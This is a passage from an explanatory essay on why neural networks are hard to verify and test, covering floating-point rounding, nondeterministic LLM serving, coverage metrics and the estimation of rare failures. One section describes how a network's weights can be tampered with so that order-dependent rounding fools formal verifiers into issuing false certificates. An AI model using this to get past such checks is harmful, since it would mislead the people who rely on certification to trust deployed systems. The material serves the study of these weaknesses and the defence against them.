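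| Order of addition | Double-precision result | Verifier's bounds |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |

The verifier calculates its lower bound by rounding down at each step and its upper bound by rounding up, so its bounds always contain the true total, 2⁵³ + 2. If it adds the two ones first, it never has to round, and both bounds are exactly 2⁵³ + 2. But a running network that starts with 2⁵³ and adds the ones separately will output 2⁵³, which is outside those bounds even though they are correct for exact arithmetic.

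A practically sound verifier would have to allow for every order the hardware might use. There are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers two at a time, so it can't simply try them all, and Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is much harder to compute. They tested several well-known verifiers on networks whose behaviour they had made depend on the order or precision of the arithmetic, and misled every one. So someone who controls a network's weights can make the running network differ from the model the verifier approved. According to Continental, the group has since written two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, that take the order of operations into account.

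Rounding can also undermine proofs about networks that nobody has tampered with. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, trained networks on handwritten digits and small photographs and checked them with a verifier called MIPVerify. They found pairs of similar pictures that the running network labelled differently, although MIPVerify had ruled this out. To find these pairs, they looked for pictures that only just passed the verifier's check, where a tiny error could change the result. They also compared five ways of computing the same type of layer in PyTorch, a standard library, and these generally rounded differently. So a list of weights doesn't fully define a running network, and a verifier has to account for the program that will run it.

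#### How much rounding matters for ordinary networks

Murray's experiments give a better idea of the practical risk. They use a certifier that computes a constant L, the most that the winning label's lead over a rival can shrink per unit of change in the picture. If the lead is m and m > Lε, no picture within distance ε of the original can get the rival label. The certifier has a machine-checked proof and calculates in exact fractions, but it assumes that the network's arithmetic is exact too.

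Murray found false certificates for all three image classifiers tested, but only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search of the test pictures found none at the standard distances for these networks, which are 0.141 to 0.3. The search could have missed some, but rounding is probably not a serious concern for a network of this kind in 32-bit arithmetic, unless someone built it to exploit rounding errors.

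The results were different when Murray altered the weights to magnify the rounding errors. The altered digit classifier was almost as accurate as the original (98.33% against 98.40%), and the certifier still approved 9,549 of its 10,000 test pictures, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For the altered CIFAR-10 classifier, at least 7.9% of the certificates were false. This is a risk for anyone who accepts a stranger's network because it comes with a certificate.

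Murray's solution is to subtract the possible rounding error from the lead:

$$m - L\varepsilon - E_1 - E_2 > 0.$$

E₁ covers the error in the lead the computer measured for the original picture, and E₂ covers the error for any other picture within distance ε. Running the network in double precision before deployment gives tighter values for both. The table shows the percentage of test pictures the certifier approved for some of the networks.

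| Network | Assuming exact arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | With double-precision measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| EMNIST-ByClass (characters) | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

For most of these networks, including rounding in the guarantee has very little downside. The new certifier also rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. Its theorems are machine-checked, but the program is ordinary Python code with no proof of correctness.

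Murray's method certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. The CIFAR-10 network has 3,072 inputs, and with u = 2⁻¹¹ the factor in the error bound is about 3.5, so the bound allows an error larger than the sum itself. This matters because large language models usually run in 16-bit formats. Many chips add up 16-bit products in 32-bit arithmetic, which should allow tighter bounds, but Murray leaves this for future work.

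Few other verifiers account for rounding in the network. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the tools that assume real arithmetic, and all five compete in VNN-COMP. Another approach is to verify the network's code with general software verifiers, which model floating-point numbers. Manino and colleagues tried eight of them on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict for 11% and a wrong one for 3%, and they couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

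#### Avoiding floating point

Another solution, which Jia and Rinard suggest, is to use networks that calculate with whole numbers. In fixed-point arithmetic, a program might store 0.75 as 75, in units of one hundredth. Adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order, provided that the total fits, so the verifier's results can match the running network's in every digit. Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, verify networks of this kind by modelling exactly what happens to each bit.

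Fixed-point networks still round, for example when they rescale a product to hundredths, but only at known places. The designer has to choose how many digits to keep and prevent overflow, the bug that broke Java's binary search.

### Language models that change their answers

Setting a language model's "temperature" to zero makes it always choose the most probable next token instead of picking one at random. With exact arithmetic, the same prompt would then always produce the same response, but in practice it often doesn't.

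A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, mainly because servers process several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the software splits its sums differently for different batch sizes. An answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the cause as numerical, not random. A common earlier explanation was that the many cores of a GPU finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the order of the sums. Willison (2025), in *11th September 2025*, had believed this until a post from the AI company Thinking Machines persuaded him otherwise. According to the post, running a language model seldom involves sums whose order depends on which core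 finishes first.

Thinking Machines wrote routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and LMSYS built them into SGLang, a program for running language models. In 50 trials with a small model, one prompt produced 18 different outputs under the normal settings but only one with the new routines. Responses took about 34% longer on average, compared with 61.5% longer in Thinking Machines' own version. *LLM-42* (2026) reported that a single request for repeatable output could cut a server's total throughput by 56%, because the other requests in the batch had to use the slow routines too.

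The slowdown from making output repeatable has since shrunk a lot. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that many fast routines already give the same result regardless of the batch. The variation comes from software switching between routines depending on the batch. By fixing the choice in advance, they got repeatable output at 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token. They also found that engineers can't tell from the source code which routines will give identical results. Eighteen settings for one model matched SGLang's repeatable mode to the last bit, while two settings for another differed on 31 of 32 results.

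#### How large the differences are

Xin and colleagues ran a model with SGLang's standard settings and changed only the load on the server. The model's answers changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. Yuan and colleagues also varied the hardware, running four models at temperature zero on 12 setups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. In bfloat16, one small reasoning model's score on a set of 30 competition problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the setups, which is fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about one point. In 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation fell to zero on the small set and 0.12 points on the large one.

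These rounding errors matter because the top two tokens are sometimes almost tied. At the point where two of the responses diverged, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In the other run, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Each run took its top token, so the later tokens were generated from different text. Reasoning models write very long responses, which gives them more chances to diverge.

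This can mislead researchers who compare models. *Phantom Gains* (2026) describes an untrained model that gave two different answers to a geometry problem from the same prompt at temperature zero. Scoring each answer once would suggest that the unchanged model had lost an ability between runs. Safety tests could be affected in the same way, but there is only mild evidence of this so far. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) found no overall effect of mixing requests in a batch on whether models refuse harmful ones, in a test that could detect a change of 4.7 percentage points. The rare changes were more often towards unsafe answers.

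#### Anthropic's missing token

Mixed precision can also cause outright faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, explains why some of Claude's responses had got worse that summer. Two of the three bugs had nothing to do with precision. The history of the third goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that on one type of chip, the most probable token was sometimes dropped at temperature zero. Claude calculated its probabilities in 16-bit arithmetic, but the compiler had converted some operations to 32 bits for speed, so different parts of the program could rank different tokens highest.

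Anthropic added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 after fixing what its engineers thought was the cause. Removing it exposed a separate compiler bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. With some batch sizes and model settings, this method could pick entirely the wrong tokens. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after the method and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

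### Which differences come from the network

Rounding errors come from computer arithmetic, as does their dependence on the order in which numbers are added. An engineering program's results would vary in the same way if a server split its sums according to load. The compiler bug belongs to the trusted base, and a similar bug could have affected any program that used the same operation. Most of the batch effect comes from decisions about how to serve the model, and removing it now adds fairly little overhead. People also choose to run models in 16 bits to save time and memory.

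Neural networks can amplify rounding errors. When two words have nearly equal scores, a tiny error can change which one a language model's software picks. The software then feeds that word back into the model, so the error can spread through the rest of the response. Some classical programs, most famously weather simulations, also amplify small errors, but multiplication and the quadratic formula don't.

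Networks also make it harder to say what an error is. Anyone can check that the root 7.45 × 10⁻⁹ is wrong. But when one run of a network picks "know" and another picks "have", the word that exact arithmetic would favour needn't lead to the better answer. More digits bring the running network closer to the formula it learned in training.

Rounding complicates Donaldson's plan to prove that a fast program for running language models gives the same results as the model's formula. The two can't match to the last digit if the formula uses real numbers and the program rounds. The theorem could instead limit the error in each score, but that wouldn't determine which token the program picks when two are almost tied. To guarantee the same tokens, the specification would probably have to fix the number format and the order of every sum.

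## What testing can and cannot show

Most programs and most trained networks have no proof of correctness, so what people know about them comes mainly from tests. Running a program on every possible input would show whether it is correct, but this is practical for only a few programs.

### Testing every input

A function of one 32-bit number has 2³² possible inputs, or about 4.3 billion. A computer that runs 100 million tests a second can try them all in 43 seconds. If every output is right, the function is correct on that machine, and nobody needs a proof. The run would also reveal the small drop in SoftSign, because the computer can compare each output with the one before.

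With two 32-bit numbers there are 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and the same computer would need about 5,800 years. A thousand computers could finish in about six years, but two 64-bit numbers would keep even them busy for about 10²⁰ years. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, the usual size for handwritten digits, has 784 brightness values with 256 levels each, which makes

$$256^{784} \approx 10^{1888}$$

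possible pictures. Nearly all of them look like static, but nobody has a rule that picks out the rest.

Nobody can test a neural network or multiplication on every input, but for multiplication people rely on a proof instead.

### How structure makes tests go further

A few tests can show much more when the tester knows a little about the program. Suppose the tester wants to check that a program computes x² + 2x + 1, and knows from reading the code that its output is a polynomial in x of degree at most 2. If the program returns 1, 4 and 9 for x = 0, 1 and 2, those three tests show that it is right for every x, at least in exact arithmetic.

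Two polynomials of degree at most d that agree at d + 1 points are identical. Their difference is also a polynomial of degree at most d, so it can be zero at no more than d points unless it is zero everywhere. Since it is zero at d + 1 points, it is zero everywhere.

The tests can't establish the limit on the degree. The polynomial x² + 2x + 1 + x(x − 1)(x − 2) also gives 1, 4 and 9 at the same three points, and it is wrong at every other x.

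Knowing only that a program is a small ReLU network helps much less. Three ReLUs can add a narrow spike to any function:

$$s(x) = \frac{2}{w}\Big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x-a) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x-a-\tfrac{w}{2}\big) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-a-w)\Big].$$

This is zero up to x = a, rises to 1 halfway along, and is zero again from x = a + w onwards. If w is one millionth and the spike lies somewhere between 0 and 1, a random test in that range hits it with a probability of one in a million. The chance that 10,000 random tests all miss it is

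$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.99.$$

A network with the spike and one without it would therefore almost always pass the same 10,000 tests.

Ordinary code can also hide an error in a tiny range of inputs, with a line such as "if x is between 0.3 and 0.300001, return the wrong answer". A reader could spot that line, but Java's binary search had no suspicious "if", and its bug went unnoticed for years. The spike shows that a network can behave this way, but not that training produces such networks. Someone would have to build the spike on purpose, using weights in the millions or spreading the steepness over several layers.

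Trained models do have isolated failures, though. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, turned school mathematics problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and made about 100,000 versions of each. They gave these to three small language models and took the most common of several answers, to filter out random slips. The remaining failures were concentrated on particular values. On one template, 81% of the failures of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite came from questions with the number 35 in a particular blank, where the model kept getting 35 × 43 wrong. On another, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b came from the fraction 2/7. Asked for 2/7 of 84 balls, it answered 12 instead of 24. Qwen2.5-Math went wrong when the figure for water in a recipe's sugar-to-water ratio was 1, because it converted one cup of water into 16 teaspoons.

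Stronger models presumably make fewer mistakes like these, but the mistakes matter for testing because nobody would have guessed 35 or 2/7 in advance. A tester who has read the code of a long-multiplication program and seen it get 34 × 43 right knows that 35 × 43 goes through the same steps. A language model's correct answer to 34 × 43 is much weaker evidence that it will get 35 × 43 right.

The graph of a ReLU network is a straight line (or a flat sheet, if the network has several inputs) between the points where a ReLU switches on or off, so a few tests on each piece would determine the network's behaviour there. But the tester would first have to find all the pieces, which is roughly the problem that the verifiers in VNN-COMP face.

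### Code coverage and neuron coverage

Programmers can't try every input, but they can measure how much of a program their tests have run. Code coverage is the share of a program's lines, or of the outcomes of its "if" statements, that at least one test has reached. Low coverage is informative because a line that no test has run could contain any mistake. Donaldson and colleagues at Google looked for code in graphics drivers that the official tests for the Vulkan graphics standard never reached, and their work led to hundreds of new tests.

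High code coverage doesn't rule out bugs. The faulty line in Java's binary search runs in every search of a non-empty list, so a few searches of a five-number list could cover the whole program without causing an overflow.

For neural networks, code coverage is close to useless. The program that runs a network mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, and a single picture is enough to run nearly all of its lines. In 2017 the developers of a testing tool called DeepXplore proposed counting the network's units instead. Neuron coverage is

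$$\frac{\text{units whose output exceeds } t \text{ on at least one test}}{\text{all units}},$$

where the tester chooses the threshold t. Researchers have since invented many variants. According to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), the main idea behind them is that internal states which ordinary inputs seldom trigger are more likely to go with errors on unusual inputs.

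A test can reach full neuron coverage and still miss the spike. If the spike is at 0.3 and the test input is x = 0.9, all three of the network's ReLUs output about 0.6, so with a threshold of 0.5, that one test gives 100% coverage. The error depends on one unit being on while the others are off, but neuron coverage counts each unit separately.

Experiments on real networks have also been discouraging. In 2020 Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues altered images to raise neuron coverage and found that the resulting tests exposed fewer errors and looked less natural. In *Antidote or Placebo?* (2026), Ren, Song and colleagues measured neuron coverage in language models, first on 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then again after adding 5,000 versions that a word-swapping program had altered until the model misclassified them. The table gives the coverage in per cent before and after.

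| Threshold | Llama 2 | BERT | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 96.6 → 96.7 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 99.1 → 99.2 |
| 0.50 | 60.3 → 60.6 | 99.9 → 99.9 | 97.0 → 97.5 |
| 0.75 | 37.1 → 40.1 | 83.0 → 85.2 | 70.1 → 72.8 |

BERT reached full coverage at the lowest threshold on tests that exposed no errors. Coverage can still rise at higher thresholds, but any new text might raise it a little, whether or not the model answers correctly. So Ren and colleagues compared small changes to the text that flipped the model's answer with small changes that didn't. For example, changing "How" to "Htow" in one question didn't affect the answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" flipped it. Averaged over all the models and seven kinds of coverage, the changes that flipped the answer raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than those that didn't. They conclude that coverage is "largely a placebo"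 for finding errors.

Most kinds of coverage were higher for a varied set of texts than for a repetitive one. Coverage could therefore help someone choose tests, though a more varied set isn't necessarily better at finding errors.

A variant from 2023, called NLC, drops the threshold and measures how widely the units' outputs vary. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that this measure can fall as tests are added. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from a unit, the variance is 100. Adding two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's inventors suggested ignoring tests that lower the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. Running the tests with +5 and −5 first gives a final score of 62.5, and running them last gives 100. On real networks, changing the order lowered the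 score by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

Even a perfect coverage measure would only describe the tests. To learn how often a program fails, someone has to count its failures.

### What a clean set of tests shows

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet in use, and a tester draws n inputs at random from the same source. The chance that it passes every test is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a clean result would be very surprising. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would make it less than 5% likely, so the largest p still allowed satisfies

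$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a network passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the statistical rule of three gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. That would be true of the network with the spike, but its actual failure rate is one in a million. A tester would need three million tests to have a 95% chance of hitting the spike at least once.

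The rule doesn't depend on what is inside the program, so it gives the same limit for a language model as for a sorting routine. But it requires the tests to resemble actual use, and any distribution shift (a difference between the tested inputs and the ones users supply) can make the limit meaningless. Many of the inputs used to fuzz lean-zip, for instance, were nothing like normal files, so 3/n isn't a reliable limit on how often an ordinary user would see a failure.

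The limit also applies only to the average over all inputs. Someone whose work often involved 2/7 would see gpt-oss-20b fail at a much higher rate than its average.

For software with very many users, even a low limit on the failure rate may not be reassuring. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. After three million clean tests, the failure rate could still be one in a million, which at that volume is about 2,500 failures a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about behaviour that developers never saw in testing.

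A test can also find no failures without showing whether safety training worked. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained the model Qwen3-8B to write safer code for comparing two secret values. The model fails if it uses a plain equality test, because the time this takes can reveal information about the secret. In 2,000 runs, neither the original model nor the retrained one typically fails. The rule of three then puts both failure rates below 0.15%, which doesn't show whether the training made any difference. It took a few hundred thousand runs to establish that the retrained model failed less often.

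Measuring a rare failure takes more tests than ruling out a common one. If a model fails once in 100,000 runs, measuring that rate with a standard error of a tenth of its size takes about 10 million runs, according to Kim, Gu and colleagues.

### Estimating failures that are too rare to count

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that "finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability". Several recent methods try to estimate that probability without millions of runs, and each relies on assumptions about how the failures behave.

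#### Testing more where failures are likely

Kim, Gu and colleagues take advantage of the way failures cluster. Their program starts by sampling questions evenly, then samples more and more often from the values that led to failures. This would exaggerate the failure rate, so it gives each result a weight. Suppose the number 35 appears in one question in 50 under even sampling but in half of the targeted ones. Each failure with a 35 then counts as

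$$\frac{1/50}{1/2} = \frac{1}{25}$$

of a failure. The weighted average is right in the long run, as long as every question that can fail has some chance of coming up. To make sure of this, they keep some even sampling in the mix.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on the template with 35 × 43, the method needed up to 156 times fewer runs than sampling evenly for the same precision. The reduction was smaller where failures were more spread out. The method also distinguished between models that look equally good on ordinary tests. Two models scored above 99.9% on the same template, but their failure rates were 0.025% and 0.061%.

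#### Making failures common and working backwards

Reichherzer and colleagues change the model instead of the questions. Safety training alters the probability that the model gives to each possible next token. By comparing the model before and after training, they can reverse this change and keep going past the original model:

$$\log p_\alpha = \log p_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,(\log p_{\text{before}} - \log p_{\text{after}}) + \text{constant}.$$

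Setting α to −1 gives the safety-trained model, and setting it to 0 gives the original. Values above 0 give models that are less safe than either. With the secret codes, 124 of 1,024 answers failed at α = 4.5, which is easily enough failures to estimate the rate.

The method then uses the probabilities of the failing answers to estimate how fast the failure rate changes with α, and extends this trend back to the real models. It assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly with α. This isn't guaranteed, but 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rates that Reichherzer and colleagues had counted directly, which were as low as a few in 100,000. The worst estimates were about eight times too low and five times too high. Each estimate used 1,024 answers that a program had judged and roughly 2,000 that didn't need judging.

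They also tried weighting the same answers, much as Kim, Gu and colleagues do. This worked well on very short code, where there is only one way to fail. On longer code, the less safe versions sometimes failed in different ways from the real model, and one estimate was more than 70 times too low. These results all come from one model writing short code from fixed prompts, and the method requires access to the token probabilities of both the real model and the less safe version.

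*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* also samples from deliberately unsafe versions of a model and weights the results. It reports estimating harmful-output rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting needs.

Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged. Their program generates many responses at once and pauses at intervals to compare them. It copies those that seem to be heading towards a failure, drops some of the others, and adjusts how much each response counts so that the average stays correct. In one test, a small model wrote a toxic story about 12 times in a million. With 14,336 samples, the better settings gave estimates that averaged close to this rate over 40 repetitions. But single estimates typically varied by more than the rate itself, and the best setting was only about twice as efficient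 as direct sampling.

#### Extending a line into unseen territory

All of these methods can produce failures to study, but Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast failures from tests that contain none. Each prompt has some probability p of getting a harmful answer, which may be one in a thousand even for a prompt the model nearly always refuses. They convert p to the score −log(−log p), fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, and extend it to estimate the highest p in a much larger set of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, the estimate was within a factor of ten of the correct value in 86% of misuse cases.

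The line can only continue a pattern already present in the tested prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, describe a model that misbehaves on one prompt in a hundred million. A million test prompts would miss the failure 99% of the time, the same odds as 10,000 tests missing the spike, but ten billion prompts in use would include about a hundred failures. When they tried the forecast on real prompts marked as toxic, it was too low for all eleven language models. They also point out that if a model's behaviour on common inputs is a poor guide to its behaviour on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only common inputs can work.

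They solve this by retraining the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. In two main experiments, a password game and a simple grid world with traps, retraining reduced the forecast's average squared error by factors of about 60 and 14. This in effect gives a network some of the regularity that a polynomial has by definition. But it takes more tests to show that a retrained network's failures follow a line, whereas the limit on a polynomial's degree can be read from its formula.

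### Fuzzing and the oracle problem

So far, the tester has always known whether an output was right. For ordinary software, a crash is wrong whatever the input, which is one reason fuzzing works so well. A fuzzer can run a program on random or deliberately malformed files for days, and nobody has to work out what the program should have done with each one. CERT Polska's *Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026) calls fuzzing one of the most effective ways of finding bugs, but says each run takes many hours to prepare. CERT Polska is building a system that uses a language model to do this preparation.

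Donaldson argues for fuzzing from experience. He had spent years on GPUVerify, a tool for proving that programs for graphics chips are free of a certain kind of error. When it couldn't find a proof, it reported a possible error, which at first looked like a real one. Then Christopher Lidbury, an undergraduate in his group, adapted Csmith to OpenCL, a language for programming graphics chips. The adapted tool found more than 50 compiler bugs with no false alarms.

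Donaldson doesn't claim that fuzzing offers guarantees. He quotes Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can be used to show "the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". This is true of nearly all software, except for functions small enough to test completely and cases like the polynomial. Donaldson adds that the number of bugs a fuzzer finds depends as much on how reliable the program already was as on how good the fuzzer is. A fuzzer may therefore find nothing because the program is reliable or because the fuzzer is poor.

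To find wrong answers as well as crashes, a tester needs an oracle, which is a way to decide whether an output is right. Donaldson tested compilers for shaders, the small programs that tell a graphics chip what to draw. The rules for shader languages leave some freedom in rounding, so there's no single correct picture to check against. His tool, GraphicsFuzz, instead compares many versions of the same shader, changed in ways that shouldn't affect the picture, such as adding code that never runs. If one version draws something clearly different, the compiler has a bug. GraphicsFuzz found bugs in every combination of graphics chip and driver that Donaldson's group tried. One bug let a malicious web page on a Samsung phone capture the contents of other browser tabs.

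Computer scientists call this metamorphic testing, and it works for databases too. For each row of a table, the statement "c is greater than 5" is true, false or unknown. If you query for each of these three groups separately and combine the results, you must get back the whole table, whatever it contains.

The methods for estimating rare failures also depend on their oracles. Kim, Gu and colleagues could calculate every correct answer, and Reichherzer and colleagues could use a simple program to spot unsafe comparisons in the short pieces of code. Liu and colleagues had to rely on a trained classifier to recognise toxic stories, which is risky when failures are very rare. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, and one response in 100,000 is toxic, about ten of every eleven flags are false alarms.

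Metamorphic tests are an obvious choice for neural networks, which rarely crash and often do tasks that have no formula for the right answer. The experiments with reworded questions were tests of this kind. If a model gives two different answers to the same factual question, we can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the correct answer. But Donaldson can argue from the rules of the programming language that his changes don't affect the picture, while English has no such rules, and even human checkers didn't always agree that two wordings of a question meant the same thing.

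A metamorphic test can also miss an error that stays the same when the input changes. If gpt-oss-20b calculates two-sevenths of 84 as 12 whatever the juggler's name is, changing the name won't reveal the mistake.

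## Failures that appear only in use

Some failures escape testing because the tests contain too few of the inputs that cause them. Suppose a network that reads X-rays gets 1% of sharp pictures wrong and 50% of blurred ones. If 1% of the test pictures are blurred, its error rate in testing is

$$0.99 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 0.50 \approx 1.5\%.$$

At a clinic with an old scanner, where 30% of the pictures are blurred, the same network has an error rate of

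$$0.70 \times 0.01 + 0.30 \times 0.50 = 15.7\%.$$

This is a distribution shift, and more tests with the original mix of pictures would only have measured the 1.5% more precisely.

Classical software can fail in this way too. Java's binary search broke when people began to search much longer lists than its programmers had imagined. But a careful reader of the code could have calculated what list length would break it, whereas nobody can work out from a network's weights how blurred a picture must be to cause a failure, or whether blur is the right problem to look for.

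### Accidental cues and underspecification

A network can also do well in tests for a reason that has little to do with its task. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, against about 1% from the other. A network could tell the two sources apart more than 99.9% of the time, so recognising the hospital system was an easy way to improve its score. The network trained on both sources ranked an X-ray with pneumonia above one without it about 93% of the time on new X-rays from those sources, but only about 82% of the time on X-rays from a third source. Testing on more X-rays from the first two systems wouldn't have exposed this weakness, because they contain the same cue.

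Often the training data can't determine which cue a network should use. Let x₁ be 1 if a lung has a suspicious shadow and x₂ be 1 if the picture has a certain hospital's mark on it. If the two always agree in the training data, then every formula of the form

$$f(x_1, x_2) = a\,x_1 + (1-a)\,x_2$$

fits that data perfectly, whatever a is. A patient at a new hospital might have a shadow but no mark, so that x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The formula then gives a, which could be 1 (look at the lung), 0 (look at the mark) or anything between.

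D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained copies of a network that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The copies scored about equally well on ordinary test pictures but varied more on unfamiliar ones, such as retinal photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. A company that trains one network and tests it in the ordinary way therefore cannot tell whether it has a copy that handles unfamiliar pictures well.

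Linear regression, the classical method of fitting a weighted sum to data, has the same problem when two inputs always agree. But its best-fitting weights are provably unique if and only if no input is a weighted sum of the others, and software can check this condition before anyone relies on the result. A network with millions of weights nearly always has very many settings that fit equally well, so a similar check would nearly always produce a warning.

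More recently, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI weather models, GenCast and FourCastNet 3, on storms from 2021 to 2023. Averaged over the whole globe, their scores differed by about 1%. Near tropical cyclones, GenCast's score was 3–5% better for most of the forecast period, but for roughly the first six days it underestimated the strongest winds by more than FourCastNet 3 did. The two models have different designs, so this is underspecification only in a loose sense. Still, a user couldn't have learned from the global score which model to trust about a hurricane's winds.

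### Reconstructing medical images

Software calculates an MRI picture from a series of measurements, each of which depends on the whole picture. A full set takes a long time, so hospitals would like to take fewer and have software fill in the rest. Many different pictures then fit the same measurements. Classical methods choose the simplest picture that fits, under a precise definition of "simplest", and theorems guarantee that their error is at most a fixed multiple of the noise, provided the true picture is simple enough and the measurements are of a suitable kind. Neural networks instead learn from earlier scans what the missing part usually looks like.

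In 2020 Vegard Antun and colleagues tested six such networks and found three kinds of failure. Tiny, carefully chosen disturbances could severely distort the picture. Small, real details, such as a tumour, could disappear. Some networks produced worse pictures when they received more measurements, because they had trained on a particular number.

There is a simple reason why networks might do this. Suppose a detail of size t changes the scanner's reading by only 0.001t. A network that correctly reconstructs a picture without the detail and another with t = 10 has to turn a difference of 0.01 in the reading into a difference of 10 in the picture. It therefore magnifies some changes a thousandfold, and noise of 0.01 could add or remove the whole detail. More generally, if two pictures differ by D, their readings differ by h, and a method reconstructs each picture to within an error of e, then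 it magnifies some change by at least

$$\frac{D - 2e}{h}.$$

Any method, whether or not it uses a network, must greatly magnify small changes in the scan data to recover details that the scanner barely registers. A classical method with a stability theorem can't magnify changes that much, so it has to leave those details out. A network scores better on past scans if it includes them, and ordinary tests don't penalise the extra sensitivity.

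In practice, classical methods have less of an advantage than Antun's results suggest. In 2021 Mohammad Zalbagi Darestani, Akshay Chaudhari and Reinhard Heckel found that classical methods were also vulnerable to deliberately chosen disturbances, and that both kinds of method lost a similar amount of quality when the type of scan changed. The classical theorems remain true, but real scans may not satisfy their conditions, and tuning a classical method on one set of scans makes it depend on those scans too.

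Matthew Colbrook, Antun and Anders Hansen proved in 2022 that better training can't always remove the instability. They constructed problems for which a good network exists but no training algorithm can reliably find it, even if the algorithm makes random choices. In one of these problems, no algorithm can get six correct digits with a probability above one half. An algorithm can get five digits, but there is no limit on how much data it may need, and it can get four with a small, fixed number of examples. The three also described conditions under which an algorithm can compute a stable network for imaging, and built some, called FIRENETs, whose layers carry out the steps of a classical method. The stability theorem for these networks comes from that classical mathematics.

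Alexander Bastounis and colleagues (2025) proved a related result about classification. For certain problems, there are networks that are both accurate and stable, but their size must depend on the data. Training a network whose size was fixed in advance will produce one that is either inaccurate or unstable. These theorems show that the existence of a good network is no evidence that training has found it, which matters because people often cite existence theorems as a reason to trust the method. They don't show that any particular hospital's network is unstable, because they are about problems built to be difficult.

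### Record-breaking weather

Physics-based models and AI models both forecast the weather every day, and anyone can check their forecasts afterwards. The physics-based models solve equations for air movement, approximating things too small to calculate, such as individual clouds. The AI models are neural networks trained on about four decades of past weather. When the temperature breaks a record for a given place and time of year, the equations stay the same, but the network's training data contains no example of such a temperature there at that time of year.

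Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. They counted a heat record whenever the temperature in a square of a global grid exceeded that square's highest for the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017, and they defined cold and wind records similarly. They found 162,751 heat records in 2020, counting each square and time separately. Over all the weather of 2020, two of the three AI models forecast temperature better than HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and all three forecast wind better. But on the records alone, HRES had smaller errors than every AI model at almost every lead time. The AI forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, and their errors grew almost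 in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record.

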